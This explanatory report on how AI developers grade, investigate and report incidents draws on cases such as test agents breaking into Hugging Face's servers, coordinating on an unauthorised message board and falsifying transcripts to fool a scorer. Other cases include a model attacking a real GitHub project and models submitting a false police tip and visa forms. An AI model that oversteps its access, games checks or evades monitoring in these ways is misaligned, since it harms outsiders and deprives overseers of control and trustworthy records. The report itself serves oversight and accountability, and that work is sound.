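| 1. Critical | Death, serious injury or a break-in to an outsider's systems | Agents leave a test environment and enter another company's servers | Full review, starting the same day |
| 2. Serious | Costly or lasting harm to particular people | A model sends a false murder tip, and a spam filter stops it | Full review, starting within three working days |
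| 3. Moderate | A nuisance to outsiders that is easy to reverse | A model submits one incomplete visa application | Short review within two weeks, or a full one if another trigger applies |
| 4. Minor | A crossed limit with no plausible harm to outsiders | A test model gets round a restriction to read harmless public data | Log it, group it with similar events and check a sample each month |

The false tip was an incident, since the model went beyond its task, but it is at level 2 because it was also a near miss for something worse. One visa application would be at level 3, but 20 of them meet the recurrence trigger and need a full review.

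Leaving near misses out would make an event's grade depend on luck. The United crew's near miss at Dulles would have scored zero on a scale of actual harm. Hoefer points out that near misses can also show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once.

People will disagree about what "readily could have" means. A developer can limit this disagreement by asking staff to name the single circumstance that prevented the harm. If the harm would have required several unlikely things to go wrong together, the event belongs on a lower level.

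### What the law requires

Legal reporting duties mostly begin at a much higher level of harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with a very large amount of computing. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

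Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, a category the law reserves for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
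- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Its Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

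The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies may sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines for a first report. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They then update the authorities at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports include an analysis of the root cause and any patterns connected to the incident, which can include patterns in near misses.

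On the day of Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) PJ Media noted that the statement specified no penalties for companies that fail to report. The task force has since put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. A Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

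### The gap that GovAI found

California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. Under the statute's loss-of-control clause, entering another company's servers counts only if somebody dies or is injured, and the deception clause requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI did notify EU authorities.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the AI governance think tank in September 2026, uses the case to argue for wider duties. The brief adds that the EU does not require an independent external investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the industry. Kara has seven recommendations for policymakers:

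1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbour arrangements.
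7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make the changes, and ensure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The Philadelphia case supports several of these. It happened in a test and caused no known injury, and the police had almost nothing to trace because the model left the name and contact fields blank. The department depended on Anthropic to find the tip and admit to it.

Mandatory reporting of near misses is harder to design than mandatory reporting of deaths. If the definition is vague and the penalties are large, one company may report thousands of trivial events while another decides that almost nothing qualifies. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring individual reports only for near misses that could easily have caused severe harm, and periodic totals for the rest.

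A developer should not use a legal reporting threshold as its own trigger for a full review, because one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 would not have met California's threshold.

### The October 2026 guidance from US agencies

Federal agencies have since addressed some of this gap, but only with voluntary guidance. The US standards agency NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It contains ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the closed environments where developers test models.

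The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to limit the task or ensure human oversight. An event can qualify even if no outsider is affected. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

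"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction helps researchers because a manipulated model needs a different fix from one that misbehaves on its own. It works badly as a trigger for a review because staff may need days to find out whether there was an attacker. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the definition leaves out attacks that matter to the businesses they affect. A developer should start the review based on what the agent did and classify the event later.

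The agencies also ask developers to set clear criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, but they list severity scores as an area for future work. For now, each company has to write its own scale, which makes it difficult to compare companies.

The agencies want developers to address root causes as well as repair the weakness the agent exploited, a point the Russian technology site iXBT stresses in *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the relevant practices. Developers should preserve the model, its test environment, and logs that nobody can secretly alter, including records of blocked actions. Humans should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them. Investigators should also look for the same control failure in similar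 agents.

Developers write the after-action report during recovery and record the decision to resume and the remaining risk. Before restarting, they should check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. If the event happened in training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

The practices may gain legal weight anyway. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. They also advise companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to protect the results from disclosure in court. Protecting the results could conflict with the agencies' request to share lessons, so a company should decide before an incident which parts of a review it will treat as privileged.

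NIST is considering a two-part update to its main incident-response publication, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and the other might cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

### Four clocks

"How soon" can refer to how long the developer takes to detect an event, how long it takes to notify the people affected, or how long reviewers take to reach and publish conclusions. Anthropic's two cases have the following dates.

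| Stage | False police tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 18 July 2026 | May and August, with the year of the August batch in dispute |
| Detection | 28 September | Late September |
| Notification | Police on 7 October | State Department on 8 October |
| Public account | 9 October | 9 October |

Police in Philadelphia criticised a delay of roughly two months. Most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the incident, which took 72 days. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police and two more to publish. Faster lawyers or a better list of police contacts could have shortened only the nine days. To detect the incident sooner, Anthropic would have needed to monitor the test as it ran or search its records earlier.

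In July Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which internet access was meant to be off, looking for incidents as severe as those it had reported that summer. It later added tests in which models were meant to have internet access, and then looked for less serious events. Starting with the most dangerous cases was sensible, but it probably explains why the tip went unnoticed for so long.

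Sources disagree about when the visa applications were submitted. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* also dates one to May 2026 but puts the other 19 in August 2026. The detection delay for the 19 was therefore either about 13 months or less than two months. The longer delay would suggest a serious weakness in Anthropic's monitoring, so a review should establish the date before it discusses causes.

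Other developers have been slow too. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach involving its Gemini model. These figures cover different intervals, so they don't show which company was slowest. Comparisons would be easier if every developer published all four dates.

California's deadline starts at discovery, and the EU code's deadlines start when a provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. If either had applied in Philadelphia, the first 72 days would not have counted. A developer that rarely looks for incidents could meet every such deadline. Developers' own rules should therefore treat slow detection as a problem, for example by requiring an explanation whenever staff find a level 1 or 2 event more than a week after it happened.

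The company must also decide what counts as detection. In the earlier email fraud example, recording Wednesday's confirmation but not Friday's alert would hide the delay that cost people their money. It is safer to log both times and measure internal deadlines from the first alert.

Slow detection also puts evidence at risk. If the false tip had come from a customer's agent, Anthropic's default 30-day retention period could have ended six weeks before anyone looked. Developers should keep logs for longer than it usually takes them to find problems.

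### The cost of reviewing too much

A low threshold for review catches more events, but each review takes people away from other work. Suppose a developer logs 400 events a month and a full review takes 60 hours of staff time. Reviewing everything would take 24,000 hours a month, or about 150 people working full time. Rather than hire them, the company would rush the reviews, and staff would start copying findings from one review to the next. Serious cases would wait behind trivial ones, and some employees would stop logging events to avoid the paperwork.

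With the severity scale, the same company might run five full reviews at 60 hours each and 20 short ones at six hours each. It could then choose 60 of the remaining 375 minor events at random and spend half an hour on each. All the reviews together would take 450 hours a month, which three people could handle.

Grouping similar events saves the most time. Twenty visa applications need only one review, provided that reviewers check whether they all happened for the same reason. Anthropic sorted its October cases into four types of behaviour, including submitting forms that a model should not have submitted. Sorting by behaviour makes a public report clear but is less useful for finding causes. The visa applications and the false tip both involved forms, yet they seem to have had different causes. The practice form was broken in the visa case. In the case of the false tip, Anthropic thinks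 the model was only producing example content for its task, which suggests that it didn't treat the submission as real.

The two cases also had a condition in common, access to live websites. HuffPost Greece reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Reviewers should group events by the conditions they suspect and allow an event to belong to more than one group. They should give each group the severity level of its most severe event, so that they don't overlook one dangerous event among dozens of harmless ones.

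Sampling checks whether staff graded the minor events correctly, but even if all 60 sampled events turn out to be minor, the company can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that 16 of the 375 deserved a higher level. It should therefore also deliberately pick some events to review, such as any that involved a government or medical website, a child or a newly released tool. If a reviewer finds one misgraded event, someone should recheck the rest of its group.

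## Choosing who investigates

Once a developer has decided that an event needs a full review, it has to choose who will run it. The people who built the system know it best and can start at once, but they would be judging their own work. A public body with legal powers has little reason to protect the company, but it may need months to learn what the builders already know. A separate team inside the company and outside investigators invited by the company fall between these two options.

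| Investigator | What it can see | What may bias it | Speed | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team that built the system | Its own records, plus much that nobody wrote down | Its own design choices are in question | Hours to days | Stopping the harm, a first timeline, minor and moderate events |
| A separate internal team | Nearly all company records, if senior managers insist on it | It shares an employer, and often company stock, with the people it questions | Days to weeks | Serious events whose effects outsiders can check for themselves |
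| Invited outsiders | What the agreement allows | They may want the company to invite them again | Weeks to months | Critical events, and any event where the public has reason to doubt the company's account |
| A public body with legal powers | Whatever the law lets it demand | Political pressure, and its own past decisions about rules or tests | Months or longer | Deaths, harm involving several companies, or a developer that won't cooperate |

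A developer can use several of these for one incident, and for a critical one it usually should.

### What in-house reviewers get right and wrong

Anthropic's reviews of its own security tests in 2026 show that an in-house team can work quickly, but also that this speed can have drawbacks. The company began searching its test transcripts on 23 July, according to a letter from Rep. Casar (2026). A week later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in which models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic thought at the time that these were closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of a simulation.

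In September Anthropic withdrew much of that diagnosis. Its staff had re-run the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw and checked whether their actions changed. The staff concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said. News outlets had made a similar mistake with the Replit agent's "confession".

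So in-house reviewers can correct themselves if they have time and can run experiments. Anthropic said it made the early error because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It could have disclosed them just as quickly while leaving the cause open.

The July search of about 141,000 transcripts had another gap: it missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed in August, while they were assembling transcripts requested by METR, the nonprofit evaluator. The missing set contained a fourth incident, so METR's request improved the review before METR had published anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

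A separate internal team avoids some of the builders' blind spots, but only if its members had no part in the events. According to Casar, citing OpenAI's own report, a team at OpenAI noticed in late May that models were communicating without authorisation, but nobody escalated the significance of this. Anyone who was told about it at the time is a witness and should not help run the review. The review team also needs authority to open records without the builders' consent, and should report to someone senior to the builders.

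### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was on contract to METR.

The three spent six days at OpenAI. The plan was for two days, but they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and the company invited them back twice. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received an overlapping set of 1,196, which a simpler search had identified by the agents' use of an improvised message board. In all, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000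 messages and files from the board.

If the investigators had stopped after the first visit, their conclusions would have rested on a small sample that the company under investigation had chosen. They also tested the final dataset by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, although many of the transcripts were missing some of the agent's actions. Any outside team can run a check like this on data it did not select.

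METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. METR is funded by donations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to *Updates*, its list of posts. The credits were worth less than 1% of that. METR's dependence on access is more serious because donors can't provide it.

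OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered. It said it started the period on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and ended it on 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that they kept compromising its own systems after 13 July. The investigators could examine neither, and the period also excluded the unheeded warning in late May.

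Within those dates they had seven questions to answer, about:

- the models involved and their intended use
- the instructions the agents received
- the sequence of events
- the agents' reasoning
- any concealment
- any collaboration between agents
- whether the test itself contributed, a question OpenAI asked them to add

They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned remediation. The inquiry also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It could therefore help establish what the agents did, but it could not determine whether OpenAI's corrective actions were the right ones.

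The investigators also couldn't query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model. Deactivating a dangerous model is reasonable, but it also rules out the kind of experiment that overturned Anthropic's first diagnosis. A developer could instead keep an isolated copy that investigators can run under supervision.

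Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Nobody could have read the material unaided in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers. The analysis agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no deliberate deception by the analysis agents but doubted that they would have detected it. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check on the agents' work.

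OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained the main model. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they describe. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response.

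### Does this count as independent?

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a plane crash investigation the way this inquiry was limited. Fortune (2026), which reported his comparison, called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts also worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

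A company can keep an inquiry away from embarrassing matters without editing the report if it sets the dates, agrees the questions, supplies the data and decides whether to invite the same people next time. The critics therefore don't need to show that anyone at OpenAI changed a conclusion.

In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their substantive claims. The footnote is unusually candid, but readers can't tell which judgments it refers to. The considerations probably had the most effect on emphasis and tone, where readers are least likely to notice it.

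They reply to the criticism by saying that access this early is valuable and sets "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them question nine researchers in some depth and supplied more data when they asked. Neither California's law nor the EU's appears to have required any of this. If METR had held out for better terms, the public might have had only OpenAI's account, which would have been a poor substitute. That account also can't fully corroborate the outsiders' findings, because OpenAI drew on their work in writing it.

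The reply justifies accepting the terms in July 2026 better than it justifies keeping them. Early entry and repeated requests for data are worth copying, but if other developers also copy the company-set dates and the exclusion of remediation, the precedent will be bad. The investigators' analysis of the evidence they received can be called independent, but the decision about what they would investigate cannot.

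### The access METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before the investigators first arrived at OpenAI, METR published a post on how outsiders could investigate misalignment incidents, in which AI agents act against the intentions of the people responsible for them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR wanted, most of which went beyond what it got.

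| METR's request | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None |
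| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Investigators learn different things from each kind of access. Transcripts show what an agent did and what reasons it gave. Running the model shows whether it would do the same again, and whether its stated reasons affected what it did. Staff can explain how the company built a dataset or why a safeguard was off. Searching the training data can show whether similar behaviour had appeared, and perhaps earned rewards, long before the incident. If it had, repairing the test environment would not remove the cause.

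METR also suggested ablation tests for the most thorough inquiries, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. These tests could be very expensive with a large model. METR accepted that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, and the inquiry at OpenAI fits that description. A full investigation would still have to follow.

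### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

The terms of METR's next incident inquiry are better, at least on paper. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The inquiry covers all four break-ins, including the one Anthropic found while preparing for the inquiry.

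As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings from this inquiry. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement in September, they ended in November, though the parties may have extended them. Casar had asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings in full and to name a date. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but it concerns the pace of AI research there. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that this report is separate from the hacking inquiry.

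That November report is still a useful guide to redaction. Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

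Anthropic had more power over another METR review but used it less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted anything. This is weak evidence that vetoes are harmless, partly because the review drew on a single company document and partly because authors who know about a veto may write with it in mind. METR's right to disclose redactions was more useful to readers, who at least learned how much of the case they had to take on trust.

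Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field can't develop safety standards if it relies on opaque judgment, because it has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Expert judgment about incidents is no more settled, since Anthropic changed its own explanation within six weeks.

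In October Anthropic adopted stronger terms for its continuing work with METR. Reuters reported that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. It is unclear whether these terms also govern the hacking inquiry.

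The arrangement does not give evaluators access to legally privileged information. This matters for incidents because a company that runs its own review under a lawyer's direction could put its most revealing documents beyond an evaluator's reach. Anthropic also still chooses its evaluators, although *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) requires them to have relevant expertise and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

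### The case for a public investigator

A company can refuse an invited evaluator, and often a politician too. When Casar wrote to Anthropic in August with questions about its incidents, the company replied within two weeks. By his account, it withheld the logs he had asked for and didn't fully answer most of his questions. He pointed out that nobody outside the company could test its assurance that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about Hugging Face with a deadline of 1 October, ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Such questions can put a company's answers on the record, but checking those answers takes people who can work through transcripts and run models.

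Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has such people. In July 2026 it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried and failed to attack a real software project. AISI and Anthropic both published analyses on 23 October (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). AISI found that the model carried on even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The two analyses support each other on the model's behaviour, but AISI was reviewing its own work on the question of whether the test had adequate safeguards. The NTSB avoids this kind of conflict because it is independent of the FAA.

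Fortune's call for a regulator that can compel evidence goes further than GovAI's recommendation that serious incidents should lead to independent investigations. A legislature could meet both by creating an investigation board, and would have several things to decide:

- The board would need the power to order a company to preserve evidence within hours.
- Its powers would have to cover running models and searching training data, since a power to demand documents would miss much of the evidence.
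- It would need money for computing. Three people used about $400,000 of credits in six days at OpenAI, and a board that accepted free credits from the company under investigation would invite the same doubts as METR.
- Like the NTSB, it should neither punish companies nor write their rules.

A board would have drawbacks too. People who can do this work are scarce, and AI companies compete for them. The board would hold several developers' secrets, which would attract thieves. It might also spend a year investigating an incident involving a model that the developer had already replaced. These are reasons to reserve the board for the most serious cases, but someone still needs to be able to insist on an answer when a company refuses to give one.

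### Terms to settle before an outside investigation begins

A company in the middle of a crisis will be tempted to keep the terms of an investigation narrow, and investigators eager for access may accept them. It is better to sign a standing agreement beforehand that covers any critical incident over several years. Investigators already engaged for the next incident have less reason to worry about being invited back. The agreement should settle the following points.

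1. Questions. These should include how the behaviour arose and whether the planned corrective actions address it. Investigators can add questions as they learn more.
2. Dates. The period starts with the first known sign of related behaviour, and investigators can extend it in either direction.
3. Models. The company keeps a runnable, isolated copy of every model involved.
4. Records. Investigators write or approve the searches that select transcripts, and test the results for completeness. The company lists anything it withholds as privileged.
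5. Training data. If investigators can't search it directly, company staff run the searches for them and hand over the results.
6. Staff. Interviews are private, as METR proposed in October. Employees receive a written list of approved channels and topics.
7. Time and computing. There is a minimum period, which lengthens if the company delivers data late, and investigators can use at least one analysis model from another developer.
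8. Money. Investigators take no fee and hold no shares in the company, and they publish the value of any free credits.
9. Redactions. The agreement lists the permitted grounds, such as security, trade secrets and personal data. Investigators may state where a redaction occurs and whether a conclusion depends on it, and may dispute it publicly.
10. Company comments. The company can correct facts by a fixed deadline. Investigators keep a record of any change they make to emphasis or tone at its request.
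11. Publication. The company has no veto, and the agreement sets a date for at least an interim report.
12. Security. Investigators explain how they will protect what they receive. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive.
13. Follow-up. The company responds in writing to each finding, and the investigators return after an agreed interval to see what has changed.

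## Establishing what happened and why

Even well-chosen investigators can't explain an incident once the evidence is gone, so their first job is to copy the records before anyone repairs or updates anything. They can then build a timeline, list possible contributing factors, and test each one.

### Preserving the evidence

Besides the logs and model settings mentioned earlier, Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep documentation of the system's design and history, and details of the tools the agent used. A developer also needs records of what its own staff saw and did, because without them reviewers can explain only the model's part in the incident.

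| Record | What it helps reviewers establish | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs, reasoning text and time stamps | What the model had to go on and what it did | Routine deletion |
| Logs from filters and other software around the model | Whether a safeguard failed or was off | Staff save only the model's own log |
| The exact model, its settings and a history of changes | Whether the behaviour was new, and whether it happens again | An update replaces the old version |
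| Files, web pages and tools the agent could reach, as they were that day | Why the action was possible | Outside services change |
| Passwords and keys the agent used | How it gained access, and who else is at risk | Staff replace them without noting where they came from |
| Alerts, staff messages and the rules in force | What people knew and what the rules asked of them | Someone edits the rule after the incident |

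Reviewers need most of these records to rerun the incident. The article *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, published by researchers on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, puts the minimum at the full message history and a snapshot of the file system. It adds that even this may not be enough if the model was using a live outside service, which may not give the same replies twice. It suggests having another language model imitate the service, though this would make the rerun somewhat less realistic.

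Stopping the harm can destroy evidence. Wiping a compromised machine, for example, makes it safe but erases its contents, so staff should disconnect and copy the machine before wiping it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as hiring software, requires providers to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes.

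OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in partly through files it had preserved. According to OpenAI's technical report, its responders kept copies of files that the company's agents had left in an outside account, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among them. When the responders contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials after a breach. The two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

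Reviewers also need to check that the logs are accurate. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators of that break-in, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer rather than investigators, but this damages the evidence just the same. A developer should write logs to storage that the agent can't reach, and compare them with a record the agent didn't produce, such as network traffic.

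### What each person knew, and when

A useful timeline records when each event happened and, in a separate column, when people learned of it. An agent might enter a server at 14:10 and trigger an alert at 14:25 that an engineer first opens at 16:30. If reviewers record only when the agent entered, they will wonder why the engineer waited more than two hours, even though she didn't know about the entry until then.

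Each entry in the timeline should name the record that supports it. To show when someone learned something, reviewers should use a record such as an opened alert or a reply to a message, and leave a visible gap where no such record exists. They should ask witnesses what they remember before showing them the timeline, since people tend to fit their memories to an account they have seen. All times should be in one time zone, because the same event can have different dates in different places. For example, 2 a.m. on 12 July in UTC, the international standard, is still 11 July in California.

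Reviewers should also expect to misread some of the record at first. Wijk and colleagues thought a recurring label in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had helped organise much of the activity.

The knowledge column is there because people who know how an event turned out are poor judges of how it looked beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). He gave people short descriptions of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes for each. He told some readers that a particular outcome had happened and told others nothing, then asked them all to estimate from the description how likely each outcome had been. Readers who weren't told the result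 gave the British about a 34% chance of winning, while those told that the British had won gave them about 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had been told the outcome to answer as if they didn't know it, and they still rated it as more likely than people who hadn't been told.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied a related error, the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than its quality at the time. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients died from it. Participants judged the decision more harshly if they read that the man died than if he lived. They had all the information the physician had, including the 8% death rate, so his death was no evidence of whether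 the decision was sensible. When asked, participants tended to say that outcomes should not affect such judgments.

A record of what people knew at each moment is a good defence against hindsight bias, because reviewers don't have to imagine how uncertain things looked. It helps less with outcome bias, which still affected Baron and Hershey's participants even though they had a complete record. Reviewers therefore also need to hide the outcome from some of the people judging a decision, as in the sorting test described earlier, or compare the decision with similar ones that ended well. If on-call staff let 40 similar alerts pass in a month and one led to a disaster, reviewers should look at all 40.

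### OpenAI's decisions before and after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's staff had several chances to step in before agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The message board stayed in use |
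| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | A server that supplied software to the agents had failed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it | They took it offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials |
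| 5–7 July | They knew which weaknesses had let the agents in | They blocked them, told the software's maker, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing they recognised as an attack on an outsider | The tests continued while agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
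| 19 July | A new alert about unusual activity, with no apparent link to Hugging Face | They investigated and soon stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Matching credentials, and the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's own investigation | They told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and disclosed it publicly the next day |

The advice of 27 June may have seemed reasonable to the responders, although it looks indefensible to anyone who knows about the break-in. They had traced the alert to a test of whether models could hack, so they may have thought they had explained it. OpenAI's account of that day includes the advice but not the reasons for it. The responders also appear not to have known how far the agents had gone. The agents had taken administrator control of the server on 26 June, but staff discovered this only on 5 July.

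Even so, the responders knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had planned, which was arguably enough to justify a pause. A reviewer would need to find out how staff usually handled alerts from hacking tests and whether there was a written threshold for stopping a test. If there wasn't, the company had a policy gap on 27 June, whether or not the advice was sound.

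The decision to resume on 7 July is easier to criticise on the basis of what staff knew at the time. Two days earlier they had found that agents could take over a server. They blocked the weaknesses they knew of, and the agents then got out through another that nobody knew about. It is fair to ask why staff expected the repaired server to hold when the agents had just discovered a new flaw in the same software, though it would be unfair to blame them for not knowing about the remaining one.

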